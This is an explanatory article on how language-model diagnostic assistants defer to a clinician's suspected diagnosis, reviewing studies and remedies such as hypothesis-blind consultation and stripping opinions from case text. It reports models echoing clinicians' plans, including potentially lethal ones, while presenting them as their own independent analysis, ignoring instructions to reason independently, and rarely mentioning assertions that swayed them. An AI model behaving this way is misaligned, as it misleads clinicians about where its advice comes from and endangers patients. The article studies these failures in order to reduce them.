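# Keeping a diagnostic assistant independent of the clinician's hypothesis: blind consultation, bias warnings, forced alternatives and consistency checks

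## How a suggested diagnosis changes a model's answer, and how a remedy is measured

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read a description of a patient and list possible diagnoses. Doctors call a ranked list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings a differential diagnosis, or differential. A clinician who asks a model for a differential usually suspects a diagnosis already. If the clinician includes that suspicion with the case, the model's list tends to move toward it, whether or not the suspicion is correct. Researchers call the general tendency to shift toward a user's view sycophancy. Deference is the narrower term for a shift toward a diagnosis the user has named, beyond what the clinical evidence supports.

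A second opinion is worth having only if it can differ from the first, so a model that defers to the clinician undermines the main reason for consulting it. Hospitals can seldom retrain a commercial model, but they control what goes into it and how often they query it. They can keep the hypothesis out of the input, remove opinions from the case text, warn the model about bias, make it consider alternatives, or query it many times and compare the answers. Any of these may discard something useful when the clinician is right.

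### An illustrative case

In this case, invented for illustration, a 61-year-old man with high blood pressure arrives at an emergency department with chest pain that began suddenly, was worst in its first minute and has since moved to between his shoulder blades. His blood pressure is 170/95 in the right arm and 130/80 in the left. His troponin, a protein that leaks from injured heart muscle, is slightly raised. He has an aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery that lets blood force the layers of the wall apart. The clinician has noticed the raised troponin and suspects a heart attack. The message to the model contains the full case and ends with that suspicion and a plan to start heparin, an anti-clotting drug that is a standard treatment for a heart attack but dangerous for a patient with a dissection.

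Without the last two remarks, the model might list dissection first, then heart attack, then a clot in the lungs. With them, it might put heart attack first and dissection third, or leave dissection out. Because a model's output varies from run to run, researchers repeat each case. Inclusion is the share of runs in which the correct diagnosis appears anywhere in the differential, and leading-diagnosis accuracy is the share in which it comes first. If the correct diagnosis drops from first to third, leading-diagnosis accuracy falls but inclusion doesn't, even though a busy reader may not read as far as the third diagnosis.

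The model might also recommend heparin under a heading that labels the recommendation as its own assessment. This is echoing, in which the model repeats the user's diagnoses or proposed next steps and presents them as its own analysis. A clinician can recognize open agreement, but an echo looks as if the model worked through the case independently and reached the same plan.

No single answer proves that the model deferred to the clinician, because the clinician has seen the patient and their suspicion is some evidence about what is wrong. Detecting deference requires comparing answers across many cases and many runs, with the clinician's opinion included in one set and omitted from the other.

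### Why a stated opinion moves the answer

A language model writes its answer a word or part of a word at a time, computing the probabilities for each next piece from everything in its input, including both the troponin result and the clinician's guess. Nothing in the basic mechanism marks the result as a finding and the guess as an opinion, and an instruction to ignore the guess is processed as text in the same way.

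Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, studied how a user's opinion changes the answers of three small open models. They chose science questions that a model answered correctly when asked plainly but wrongly once the user had named a wrong option. Then they copied the model's internal state from the plain run into the run with the opinion, one layer of the network at a time, to find the layer at which the right answer returned. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion was already having an effect at around layer 12 and biased the model's retrieval of its answer, which happened only after layer 16. Switching off a small set of the components that carried the opinion removed most of the agreement and only slightly reduced accuracy on plain questions. The study used one-step factual questions and models far smaller than the leading ones, so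 the layer numbers don't carry over to a commercial assistant, though the order of events may well do so.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that flattery explains little of why models defer to a suggested answer. They gave four recent models, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, questions that each model could answer, and added a claim in favour of a wrong option. The models followed the claim when it came from the user, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible outside source. Telling a model that only a private grader, and not the user, would see its answer made little difference. On this account, a model that defers is doing something useful, revising its answer in light of new information, but doing it too readily. This is awkward for medicine, because a clinician's opinion is the sort of claim that looks reliable.

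Training on human approval can add to the effect. Developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and then tune the language model toward high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to agreement with a mistaken user. In the idealised case, tuning multiplies the probability of each possible answer by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Let p be the share of answers that agree with the mistaken user before tuning, a the average weight on those answers, and c the average weight on answers that correct the user. After tuning, the share that agrees is

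pa / (pa + (1 − p)c).

With illustrative values of 20% for p, 1.5 for a and 1 for c, agreement rises to about 27%. With p at 1%, it rises only to about 1.5%. If raters' preferences lead the reward model to score agreement higher, tuning strengthens a model's existing tendency to agree but has little effect on a model that was nearly certain of the right answer.

In one public example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing it three days later. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI, as quoted by Futurism, said this weakened the influence of the main reward signal.

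Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models and found most of it in place before preference training began, so it would be wrong to put most of the blame on preference training. That stage raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. On the benchmark closest to diagnosis, in which users dispute correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, it lowered the score in two of the three models. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of preference data and found that the more agreeable answer was preferred only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 points. The difference was often largest where the user was right and agreement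 was the proper response.

### A test with clinicians' reasoning

Much of the evidence on remedies comes from two studies that measured the loss before trying to repair it. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) is the closer of the two to clinical use. The researchers took 61 case records published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between January 2024 and January 2026 and cut each down to a vignette, a written case description with history, examination and test results but none of the published discussion. They tested eight models in 21 configurations, each a model at a particular setting for how much it reasons before answering. Each configuration was run on each case 20 times under each of three conditions, for a total of 1,220 runs per configuration in each condition.

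In the first condition, the model received only the vignette. In the second, it also received expert input from the journal's own discussion, consisting of sensible next steps and a differential that included the correct diagnosis. In the third, the researchers made this input misleading by deleting the correct diagnosis from the expert's list without replacing it, and changing the next steps to ones an inexperienced doctor might propose. In a case of pernicious anaemia, for example, the list still included viral infections, leukaemia and autoimmune diseases, but the plan became high-dose steroids, broad-spectrum antibiotics, a full-body scan and discharge with iron tablets.

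In all three conditions, the prompt asked for an independent analysis, and where it included clinician input, it told the model not to mimic the clinician. The baseline therefore already includes the simplest safeguard, instructed independence, in which the model sees the hypothesis but is told to reason alone. Any loss occurred despite this instruction.

Expert input raised inclusion in every configuration, by 20.4 points on average. Misleading input lowered it by 5.4 points on average, and the drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The change ranged from a gain of 0.2 points to a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Leading-diagnosis accuracy followed the same pattern and fell significantly in 13 configurations. The table shows inclusion for seven of the configurations that Lopez and colleagues tested, pooled over all 61 cases.

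| Configuration | Vignette alone | Misleading input | Expert input |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 26.8% | 91.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 44.5% | 27.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 75.5% | 65.1% | 95.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 82.5% | 80.8% | 96.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no extended reasoning | 70.5% | 67.3% | 89.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 76.6% | 73.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | 78.9% | 79.1% | 88.1% |

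The last column is hard to interpret because the expert's list contained the right answer, so a program that only copied the list would score 100%. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning and some certainly comes from copying, but the study design cannot separate them. One result suggests a good deal of copying. With expert input, the share of runs in which the model's next steps matched three or more of the clinician's rose from 20.3% to 53.8% in the median configuration. The models also repeated bad advice. Of the misleading next steps that reviewing clinicians had rated as capable of causing death, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% at least once in its 20 runs, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning.

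The average loss of 5.4 points may understate the effect of a clinician's suggested diagnosis, partly because the misleading input was mild. The model saw a plausible list that omitted the correct diagnosis, whereas the clinician in the chest pain case tells the model that the patient has a particular wrong disease. Lopez and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on reasoning that real clinicians had submitted in an earlier study, using 25 submissions whose differentials lacked the correct diagnosis. Inclusion of the correct diagnosis stayed at 100% in three of the five cases covered, but fell from 100% to 77.5% in a fourth and from 90% to 2.2% in the fifth. This test used one older model and only a few cases, but it shows that an average can conceal large differences between cases.

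The other reason is that some models may have seen the published cases during training. The researchers compared cases from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. In their table, all four Claude Sonnet 4.5 configurations did significantly better on the older cases when the input was misleading, although the researchers write that no model did. Without extended reasoning, that model's inclusion rose from 74.8% to 75.8% with misleading input on cases from before its cutoff, but fell from 66.0% to 58.5% on later ones. Across the 17 configurations that allow the comparison, inclusion was 0.8 points higher on the later cases than on the older ones with the vignette alone, and 4.1 points lower with misleading input. This is only suggestive, because the two groups contain different cases. It does fit the researchers' remark that a model should be harder to mislead if it has already seen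 the answer, which it cannot have done with a real patient.

### A test with patients' beliefs

Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, used more cases and pressed the model much harder towards a wrong answer. They started from 1,273 four-option multiple-choice questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam. For each question, a small model, GPT-4o-Mini, picked the most misleading wrong option and then played a patient convinced of it. This patient disclosed the clinical facts but emphasised those that fitted the belief and played down the rest. The model under test never saw the original question. It talked with the patient for three rounds and then had to choose one of the four options. In the comparison condition, the patient described the same facts fully and favoured no diagnosis.

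All six models did worse with the convinced patient, by 7.0 to 39.0 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost the least, falling from 72.8% to 65.8%. GPT-4o fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 64.0% to 25.0%, the score expected from guessing among four options. Between 46.7% and 81.0% of the wrong answers matched the patient's preferred option, compared with the third expected if the errors had been random.

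These figures concern patients' beliefs, so applying them to clinicians requires an inference. A model might give a doctor's opinion more weight than a patient's, and a doctor's errors are probably harder to spot. The researchers describe their patient as a stress test that may overstate the effect in ordinary consultations. The patient's slanted account also changed how the evidence was presented, whereas Lopez and colleagues kept the vignette identical. The six models are old, and newer ones do better but are still susceptible. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) held the clinical evidence fixed in *The Patient Is Always Right?* and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna adopted a patient's wrong but plausible diagnosis in 10.7% and 15.7% of conversations, respectively.

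Losses from the two designs can't be compared directly. GPT-4o, in slightly different versions, lost 29.8 points in the first design and 8.5 in the second, although the second applied more pressure. The answer format probably explains part of the difference, because a model writing its own list can leave out the right answer, which is always present when the model chooses among four printed options.

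### Recovered share and remaining gap

Comparing remedies across such different tests takes a measure relative to the loss. Four accuracies are enough. Let N be accuracy with neutral input, meaning input in which nobody favours a diagnosis, and M accuracy with misleading input, both without the remedy. Let N′ and M′ be the same two accuracies with the remedy in use. Then

Recovered share = (M′ − M) / (N − M)

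Remaining gap = N′ − M′

The recovered share is the accuracy that the remedy regains under misleading input, divided by the accuracy lost to that input. The remaining gap is the difference in accuracy with and without misleading input when the remedy is applied in both conditions.

In the patient test, for example, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82.3% to 73.8%, a loss of 8.5 points. One of the prompts that Zuo and colleagues tried raised it to 78.6%, recovering 4.8 points, or 56% of the loss. The remaining gap cannot be calculated from their tables, because it requires N′, the accuracy with the same prompt and an unbiased patient, and they tabulate the prompt's results only for the biased patient.

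That omission matters because a remedy can raise accuracy without reducing deference. If the remedy brings in a stronger model, or a prompt that makes the model more careful, accuracy rises with every kind of input, and the recovered share includes the whole rise as if it came from resisting the suggestion. When Zuo and colleagues handed Gemini 1.5 Pro's final decision to a second model, the recovered share was 139%, which looks like a complete cure. But accuracy with the unbiased patient had also risen, from 72.8% to 81.0%. Accuracy with the biased patient was now 75.5%, so the gap had narrowed only from 7.0 points to 5.5, and most of the deference remained.

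The recovered share also becomes unreliable when the original loss is small. Gemini 3 Flash lost 2.9 points in the clinician test, so a one-point chance fluctuation would move its recovered share by about 34 percentage points. The measure has no meaning for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning, which lost nothing.

Neither formula accounts for cases where the clinician was right. A model that ignored everything its user wrote would have a remaining gap of zero, but it would also ignore a doctor who had correctly suspected the dissection. Experiments on in-context updating by Shapira and colleagues show that this is a practical worry. They included questions that the models had at first got wrong, for which they suggested the correct answer. Claude Opus 5 resisted good corrections along with bad ones. It adopted the user's suggestions 21% of the time, and suggestions from a source described as trustworthy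 27% of the time. The rates for Claude Sonnet 5 were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 would therefore look much safer than Sonnet 5 if only the user's suggestions were counted. Prompts that warned against sycophancy mentioned only the user, but they lowered the adoption rates for both sources together, with a correlation of 0.87 across the four leading models.

How much this costs depends on how often clinicians are right. If their input contains the correct diagnosis in a share q of cases, the net effect of a remedy on accuracy is

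q × (change with expert input) + (1 − q) × (change with misleading input).

By the averages from Lopez and colleagues, a hospital that withholds the clinician's input from the model loses 20.4 points of inclusion when the clinician is right and gains 5.4 when the clinician is wrong. Withholding therefore raises average inclusion only if q, the share of cases in which the clinician is right, is below about 21%, which would be a poor record for any clinic. But this calculation overstates the harm of withholding, because much of the 20.4 points comes from the model repeating a diagnosis the clinician had just typed in. Leaving dissection off the list does little harm to a doctor who already suspects it. It is much more harmful if the model, told to distrust the suspicion, argues for a heart attack and the scan is delayed. So when the hypothesis is correct, a test should measure whether the model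 still ranks the right diagnosis first and whether it steers the clinician away from it, as well as inclusion.

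## Asking for a differential before the model sees the clinician's hypothesis

In a hypothesis-blind consultation, the clinician asks the model for a differential without including anyone's suspected diagnosis in the input, then compares the answer with their own view. This prevents the model from deferring to a suspected diagnosis, takes no special software and works with any model.

The clinician first writes out the history, examination findings and test results. In the chest pain case, this includes the troponin and the blood pressure in both arms, but not the suspected heart attack or the planned heparin. The question must also be neutral, because asking "Could this be a heart attack?" or asking the model to rule one out reveals the hypothesis. The clinician then asks for a ranked differential, with the findings for and against each diagnosis, and saves the answer before typing anything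 else or comparing it with their own list.

The main reason to ask for the model's differential first is that it may include diagnoses missing from the clinician's own list. If the model ranks aortic dissection first and cites the 40-point difference in blood pressure between the arms, the clinician has a reading to repeat and a reason to order a scan before giving heparin. A bare list of disease names would not provide either. Saving a copy of the model's first answer helps because the model may change it once the discussion begins, and the original list is easy to lose track of.

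Even when the clinician doesn't state a hypothesis, it can influence which findings the model receives. A clinician who is sure of a heart attack may never measure the blood pressure in the left arm, or may leave it out of the message, so the model works from findings that already favor a heart attack. Hospital records also tend to contain earlier doctors' suspicions, so pasting in a whole record can still give the model a hypothesis.

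### Three arrangements that are easy to confuse

Clinicians can ask for an independent opinion in three ways that look much alike on the screen. All three can begin with the same text:

> A 61-year-old man with high blood pressure has chest pain that began suddenly, was worst in its first minute and has since moved to between his shoulder blades. Blood pressure is 170/95 in the right arm and 130/80 in the left. Troponin is slightly raised. List the most likely diagnoses in order, with the findings for and against each, and the tests you would do next.

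When using a separate session, the clinician sends only this and never states the hypothesis. The clinician then compares the two lists on paper or pastes both into a new session.

When the model answers first within a single session, the clinician sends the same text and saves the reply. The clinician then writes, "I suspect a heart attack and plan to start heparin. How does that compare with your list?" The hypothesis can affect everything the model writes from then on, but not the saved reply.

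With instructed independence, the clinician sends a single message that gives the same findings and then says, "I suspect a heart attack and plan to start heparin. Analyse the case independently before you consider my view, and do not copy my diagnosis." The reply may well open with a section headed "Independent analysis" and then compare that analysis with the clinician's view. It looks just like the record of a session in which the model answered before seeing the clinician's view.

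When the clinician withholds the hypothesis, the model computes its first answer from the findings alone. Under instructed independence, the message includes the hypothesis, and the instruction can at best weaken its effect, because everything in the model's input affects every word of its reply. A human colleague could take the hypothesis in a sealed envelope and write down an opinion before opening it, but a model has no equivalent way to set aside part of a message.

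Clinicians can easily break the blinding by accident. If the clinician has already discussed the patient in the same session, or the assistant carries over memories from earlier conversations, the input may already contain the hypothesis. A follow-up question such as "Why not a heart attack?" also reveals it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) told the 70 doctors to open a new session for every case, and six broke this or another step of the procedure at least once.

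Software can enforce the order instead. *Diagnostic Teammate*, a demonstration website that cites the trial, makes two separate calls to a model. The model produces its differential before the clinician's list is added, and the site then combines the two lists and labels the source of each suggestion.

### How well an instruction to ignore the hypothesis works

The trial also gave the first sign that telling a model to work independently fails to make it independent when working doctors use it. Everett and colleagues built a custom version of GPT-4 for the trial. In one group, the model analysed each case before the doctor did. In the other, the doctors worked alone first, then pasted in the vignette and their own answers. The system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model, instructed GPT-4 to complete its own analysis "BEFORE making any consideration of the physician's input".

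The researcher who ran the sessions noticed in the transcripts that GPT-4 did not seem to be following this instruction. The team therefore drew 58 encounters at random, 29 from each group, covering two of the trial's vignettes. When the input included the doctor's answers, the model's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 14 of 29 encounters (48%). When the model went first, its analysis contained all three diagnoses from a doctor in the other group in only one of 29 (3%). Full agreement on next steps was 52% in the first group and 24% in the second. The team planned this comparison only after seeing the transcripts, and two vignettes are very few, but the difference in diagnoses is large to put down to chance.

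Lopez and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale. Their prompt, too, told the models not to mimic the clinician. On the 61 journal cases, the share of runs in which the model's differential had three or more diagnoses in common with the expert's was 65.8% when the model saw only the vignette. It rose to 93.5% when the expert's list was in the input. (Both figures are medians across the 21 configurations.)

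They then used GPT-4o to re-analyse 67 answers that real clinicians had submitted in the Everett trial, and the share rose from 8.3% to 79.4%. The 8.3% is so low partly because the trial asked doctors for only three diagnoses, so the model had to match a doctor's whole list to have three in common. Overlap in next steps rose from 12.6% to 75.2%.

Some overlap is expected without any influence, because a competent model and a competent doctor will often suggest the same diseases. But if the instruction had worked, the two figures in each pair would have been about equal. In some runs, the expert's reasoning may have been a good reason for the model's answer to move towards the expert's, but that answer was then no longer the independent opinion the prompt was meant to produce.

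Lopez and colleagues included the instruction in every condition, so they did not measure how much the models would have copied without it, and the instruction may still have reduced copying. Seeing the expert's list affected every configuration, but the size of the effect varied widely. The list raised the proportion of the expert's diagnoses that a model repeated by 10.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro at low reasoning, and by 48.5 points for Qwen3-80B Instruct, an open model from Alibaba.

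### What withholding the hypothesis restores

When GPT-5 ran without extended reasoning, misleading input lowered the share of runs that included the correct diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, a net loss of about 127 of 1,220 runs.

A blind consultation removes this loss. The clinician sends the same message whether their list is right or wrong, so the model's accuracy is 75.5% in both cases. In the earlier formulas, N′ and M′ both equal N, so the recovered share is 100% and the remaining gap is zero, apart from chance variation between runs. No experiment is needed to establish this, and it holds for every model that loses accuracy when it sees a wrong list, provided that no trace of the hypothesis gets into the input.

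Withholding the clinician's hypothesis restores a model's unaided accuracy but cannot improve on it. GPT-5 without extended reasoning still omitted the correct diagnosis in about a quarter of its blind runs. For Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning, misleading input did not reduce how often it included the correct diagnosis on average, so withholding the hypothesis would not have raised that average.

Withholding the clinician's hypothesis also prevents the model from echoing it. A model that hasn't been shown the heparin plan may still recommend heparin by mistake, but the error then comes from how it interpreted the findings. If it agrees with the clinician, the agreement is some evidence for the plan. When the model is shown the plan and told to reason independently, the clinician can't tell whether a matching recommendation is independent or just repeats the plan.

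### How much of the gain from expert input is real

Withholding the clinician's hypothesis also forgoes the gain from expert input, which averaged 20.4 points of inclusion and ranged from 9.2 for Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning to 44.2 for Qwen3-80B Instruct. GPT-5 without extended reasoning gained 20.3 points, about twice what it lost to misleading input.

But copying inflates this gain, and a copied diagnosis gives the clinician no new information. A better measure is whether the correct diagnosis is on at least one of the two lists, the clinician's or the model's. With expert input, it is always on the clinician's list, so withholding the hypothesis from GPT-5 makes no difference. With misleading input, only the model can supply the diagnosis, and withholding the hypothesis from GPT-5 raises the share of cases in which it does by 10.4 points.

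This measure favors blind consultation too much in one respect. A doctor considering five diagnoses may badly need to know which is most likely, and a model that moves the right one to the top has helped. Expert input raised leading-diagnosis accuracy in all 21 configurations. Copying alone explains this less easily, because a list of plausible diseases doesn't by itself show which one is correct.

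But the input contained other clues. Even a random choice from a list of five diagnoses would be right one time in five if the correct one were among them. The expert's next steps, including confirmatory scans and targeted blood tests, were also ones that the doctors in the published case had taken to reach the diagnosis. In the chest pain case, a plan to scan the aorta would point to dissection almost as clearly as naming it. So even the gain in leading-diagnosis accuracy comes partly from the clinician's own knowledge.

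Differences between models also suggest that they copied the expert's diagnoses. When blind to the expert's input, GPT-5 without extended reasoning and Gemini 3 Pro at high reasoning included the correct diagnosis at similar rates, 75.5% and 78.9%, so they had similar room to improve. If expert input mainly helped models reason, the two should have gained by similar amounts, but GPT-5 gained 20.3 points and Gemini gained 9.2. The two Gemini 3 Pro configurations were among those that took least from the clinician in general, whereas Qwen3-80B Instruct had both the largest rise in repeated diagnoses and the largest gain in including the correct one. Qwen's gain is weaker evidence, because that model started lower and had more room to improve. Gemini's independence also had a drawback, since at high reasoning it omitted the correct diagnosis in 11.9% of runs even when the expert had just named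 it.

A cleaner test would replace the correct diagnosis in the expert's list with a wrong one that looks equally plausible. If models adopted the wrong diagnosis as often as the right one, the gain would come from copying; a much lower rate would mean they were checking the list against the findings. Lopez and colleagues deleted the correct diagnosis for their misleading input, which doesn't distinguish copying from checking.

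The submissions from real clinicians allow a more practical comparison, because they contain right and wrong lists in the proportions that doctors produced. The 92 submissions covered six cases and included the 25 that lacked the correct diagnosis. For each submission, Lopez and colleagues ran GPT-4o 20 times with the vignette alone and 20 times with the clinician's answers added. When their counts are pooled over all 92 submissions, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis in 98.5% of the blind runs and 89.3% of the runs where it saw the clinician's answers. Seeing those answers lowered the rate by 9.1 points, even though almost three-quarters of the submissions contained the correct diagnosis.

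| GPT-4o on real clinicians' submissions | Submissions | Vignette alone | With the clinician's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 6, submissions lacking the diagnosis | 9 | 90.0% | 2.2% |
| Case 6, other submissions | 5 | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| Case 6, all submissions | 14 | 90.0% | 36.4% |
| All six cases | 92 | 98.5% | 89.3% |

Most of the harm came from the sixth case. Nine of the 14 doctors who attempted it missed the diagnosis, while GPT-4o working alone found it nine times out of ten. A second opinion is most useful in a case like this, but GPT-4o lost nearly all of its advantage when it saw the doctors' answers first. When the doctors' input was good, GPT-4o included the correct diagnosis 8 points more often with it than without it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

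This result conflicts with the earlier calculation from the journal cases, in which withholding the clinician's input raised average inclusion only if clinicians were right less than about 21% of the time. The difficulty of the cases explains most of the conflict. GPT-4o already got five of the six trial cases right in every blind run, so a correct hypothesis could improve its answers very little and a wrong one could only make them worse. The journal cases are much harder, so a hint could help the models a lot. Six cases and one old model are too little evidence to tell a hospital what to expect, but they suggest that showing the hypothesis becomes less useful as models get better at diagnosis unaided.

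### Which models should go first

Lopez and colleagues recommend a "model-first" workflow for highly conformist models, in which clinicians obtain the model's differential before entering their own reasoning. Highly conformist models change their answers to match a clinician's argument, whether the argument is right or wrong. Of the models they tested, GPT-4o, LLaMA-3.3-70B and Qwen3-80B Instruct clearly fitted this description. For stubborn models, such as GPT-5 with reasoning switched on, they advise clinicians to treat the model as a separate second opinion rather than a discussion partner.

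The recommendation looks too narrow, because misleading input also lowered accuracy in most of the other configurations, including GPT-5 without extended reasoning. A hospital also can't easily know how a newly updated model will behave until someone has tested it. Letting the model answer first takes one extra message. The clinician can still share the hypothesis afterwards in case it helps the model, and the blind differential is saved for comparison.

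A stronger reason for telling the model the hypothesis at the start is that the clinician has examined the patient and may have noticed something that isn't in the notes. The clinician can report much of this as findings, such as "He is pale, sweating and can't lie still", without stating a conclusion. An impression the clinician can't put into words is harder to pass on, and a blind consultation loses it until the clinician reveals the hypothesis.

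### Precedents in radiology and forensic science

Human experts have the same difficulty, and some professions have long had procedures for it. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and the software can hide the first reader's decision from the second by showing only "Entered". Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed records from 1,119,191 women. When the first reader had recalled a woman for further tests, the second disagreed in 38.6% of cases if that decision was hidden and 33.0% if it was visible.

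More disagreement does not necessarily improve accuracy, and Cooper and colleagues found no clear difference in the number of cancers detected. Most screening centres blinded either nearly all their second readers or nearly none, so other differences between centres may have affected the results. English centres send disagreements to a further reader or a group, which may limit the harm either reader can do. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study of a programme without this step, in which blinded double reading detected 83% of cancers and unblinded reading 76%, but blinded reading also led to more biopsies that found nothing malignant.

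An independent second reader finds more disease but also raises more false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 screening mammograms, the second reader found 82 cancers in addition to the 616 the first had found. To find them, the programme recalled another 612 women, most of whom did not have cancer. A blind differential from a model will likewise contain some diagnoses that the clinician was right to leave out, and ruling them out takes time and tests.

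Forensic scientists use a related method called linear sequential unmasking. *Biased and Biasing* (2025) describes it as a procedure in which the examiner starts with the evidence and learns about the suspect or the theory of the crime only later. There is little evidence on whether this improves accuracy. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) cites a European study of firearms casework in which the odds of two examiners disagreeing were five times higher when the second did not know the first one's conclusion. Nobody knew the true answers in those cases, so the study couldn't show which examiners were right.

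Researchers have tested this sequence in more detail with fingerprint examiners. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison*, had 170 examiners mark the features of a crime-scene print before seeing the print they were to compare it with, and recorded every later change. The examiners added or deleted features in 90.3% of identifications. Many of these changes were probably harmless, since a second look with more time turns up new detail. But in the one false identification in the study, the examiner had added almost all the matching features after seeing the other print.

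The FBI made a similar mistake after the 2004 Madrid train bombings, when it matched a print to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent American lawyer. According to Ulery and colleagues, the first examiner had reinterpreted five of the seven points marked on the print to fit Mayfield's better. Advocates of the linear procedure let examiners revise their first markup, but require them to document it before they see the other print and to record any changes separately. A clinician who saves the model's blind differential can likewise compare it with the model's later answers to see what changed.

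## Removing opinions from the case text and passing it to a second model

A clinician who leaves their own suspicion out of the message may still pass on someone else's, because a triage nurse, an ambulance crew or a family doctor has often already named a disease in the chart. Researchers have tried two ways to prevent this. One is to rewrite the case without the opinions before asking for a diagnosis. The other is to have one model take the history and a second model, which took no part in the conversation, make the diagnosis.

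### How a suspected diagnosis gets into the record

Opinions are easiest to spot in lines that name a disease, such as a referral question ("Heart attack?"), the triage nurse's label, the problem list, or the impression at the end of an earlier note. These lines can sway doctors too. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* lists triage labels, preliminary test results and other clinicians' first impressions as sources of anchoring, in which early information unduly influences later judgment. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* illustrates anchoring with the same mistake as in the chest pain case, where a clinician first takes an aortic dissection for a heart attack.

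A single added sentence can strongly affect a language model's answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice medical questions. In one version the sentence asserted that a particular wrong option was correct, and in another it gave invented clinical evidence for that option. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 49% of the time after the bare assertion and 21% of the time after the evidence. An assertion attributed to an authority raised GPT-5.4's choice of the wrong option by 71 percentage points, one with no stated source by 53, and one attributed to the patient by only 4.

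Anyone who edits or summarises a chart should therefore be careful with attributions. These figures suggest that "Patient thinks it is a heart attack" is fairly harmless, but shortening it to "possible heart attack" removes the source and may make the claim far more persuasive. The model's answer is also unlikely to reveal the influence. In a subset of questions with unattributed assertions, 87% of GPT-5.4's replies did not mention the assertion.

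A suspicion recorded in one document can also be carried into the next. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, took the records of 300 hospital admissions and planted in one note a hedged mention of a disease that appeared nowhere else in the record. A second model, Gemma-4-26B, then summarised the hospital stay from the altered record and from a matching record without the mention. When the planted disease was one that often accompanies the patient's main diagnosis, it appeared in the summary of the altered record but not in the other summary in 24.6% of cases, compared with 16.1% when it was not. The summaries nearly always presented the disease as a possibility, and standard measures of summary quality did not detect the change. The study did not test diagnoses, but a summary is the sort of text that a busy clinician would paste into a diagnostic assistant.

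A doctor can suggest a diagnosis to a model even by denying it. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a doctor writes that a cancer is unlikely to have returned, but does so only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model may read the remark as a sign that the doctor is seriously considering a recurrence.

Deleting every disease name would remove the clinician's opinions, but it would also remove too much useful information. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used real emergency records to compare diagnoses named in the text with diagnoses that a reader had to infer from the findings. Without extra training on such records, language models recovered 37% to 65% of the named diagnoses but only 3% to 31% of the others. A clinician working from the same text recovered 45% of the named diagnoses and 48% of the others. The models evidently rely on the names they are given, so a wrong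 name can do a lot of harm, but a model may fail to infer a correct diagnosis if its name is deleted. A sensible rule is to keep established history, such as "Heart attack in 2019", and delete suspicions about the present illness, such as "?heart attack".

Treatments can suggest a diagnosis that nobody has written down. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a model that assumed a patient had HIV because the patient was taking co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, and then fixed on Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. The patient was HIV-negative and was taking the drugs to prevent infection after a transplant. The more likely diagnosis was a relapse of the patient's lymphoma.

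The choice of tests is even harder to deal with. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 visits to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients with heart failure who were short of breath. Their breathlessness could mean worsening heart failure or a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In 4.1% of visits, the reason recorded at triage mentioned heart failure. After adjustment for patient differences, doctors tested for a clot in 8.8% of these visits and 13.4% of the rest. They ordered BNP, a blood test for heart failure, in 78.0% and 71.1% respectively.

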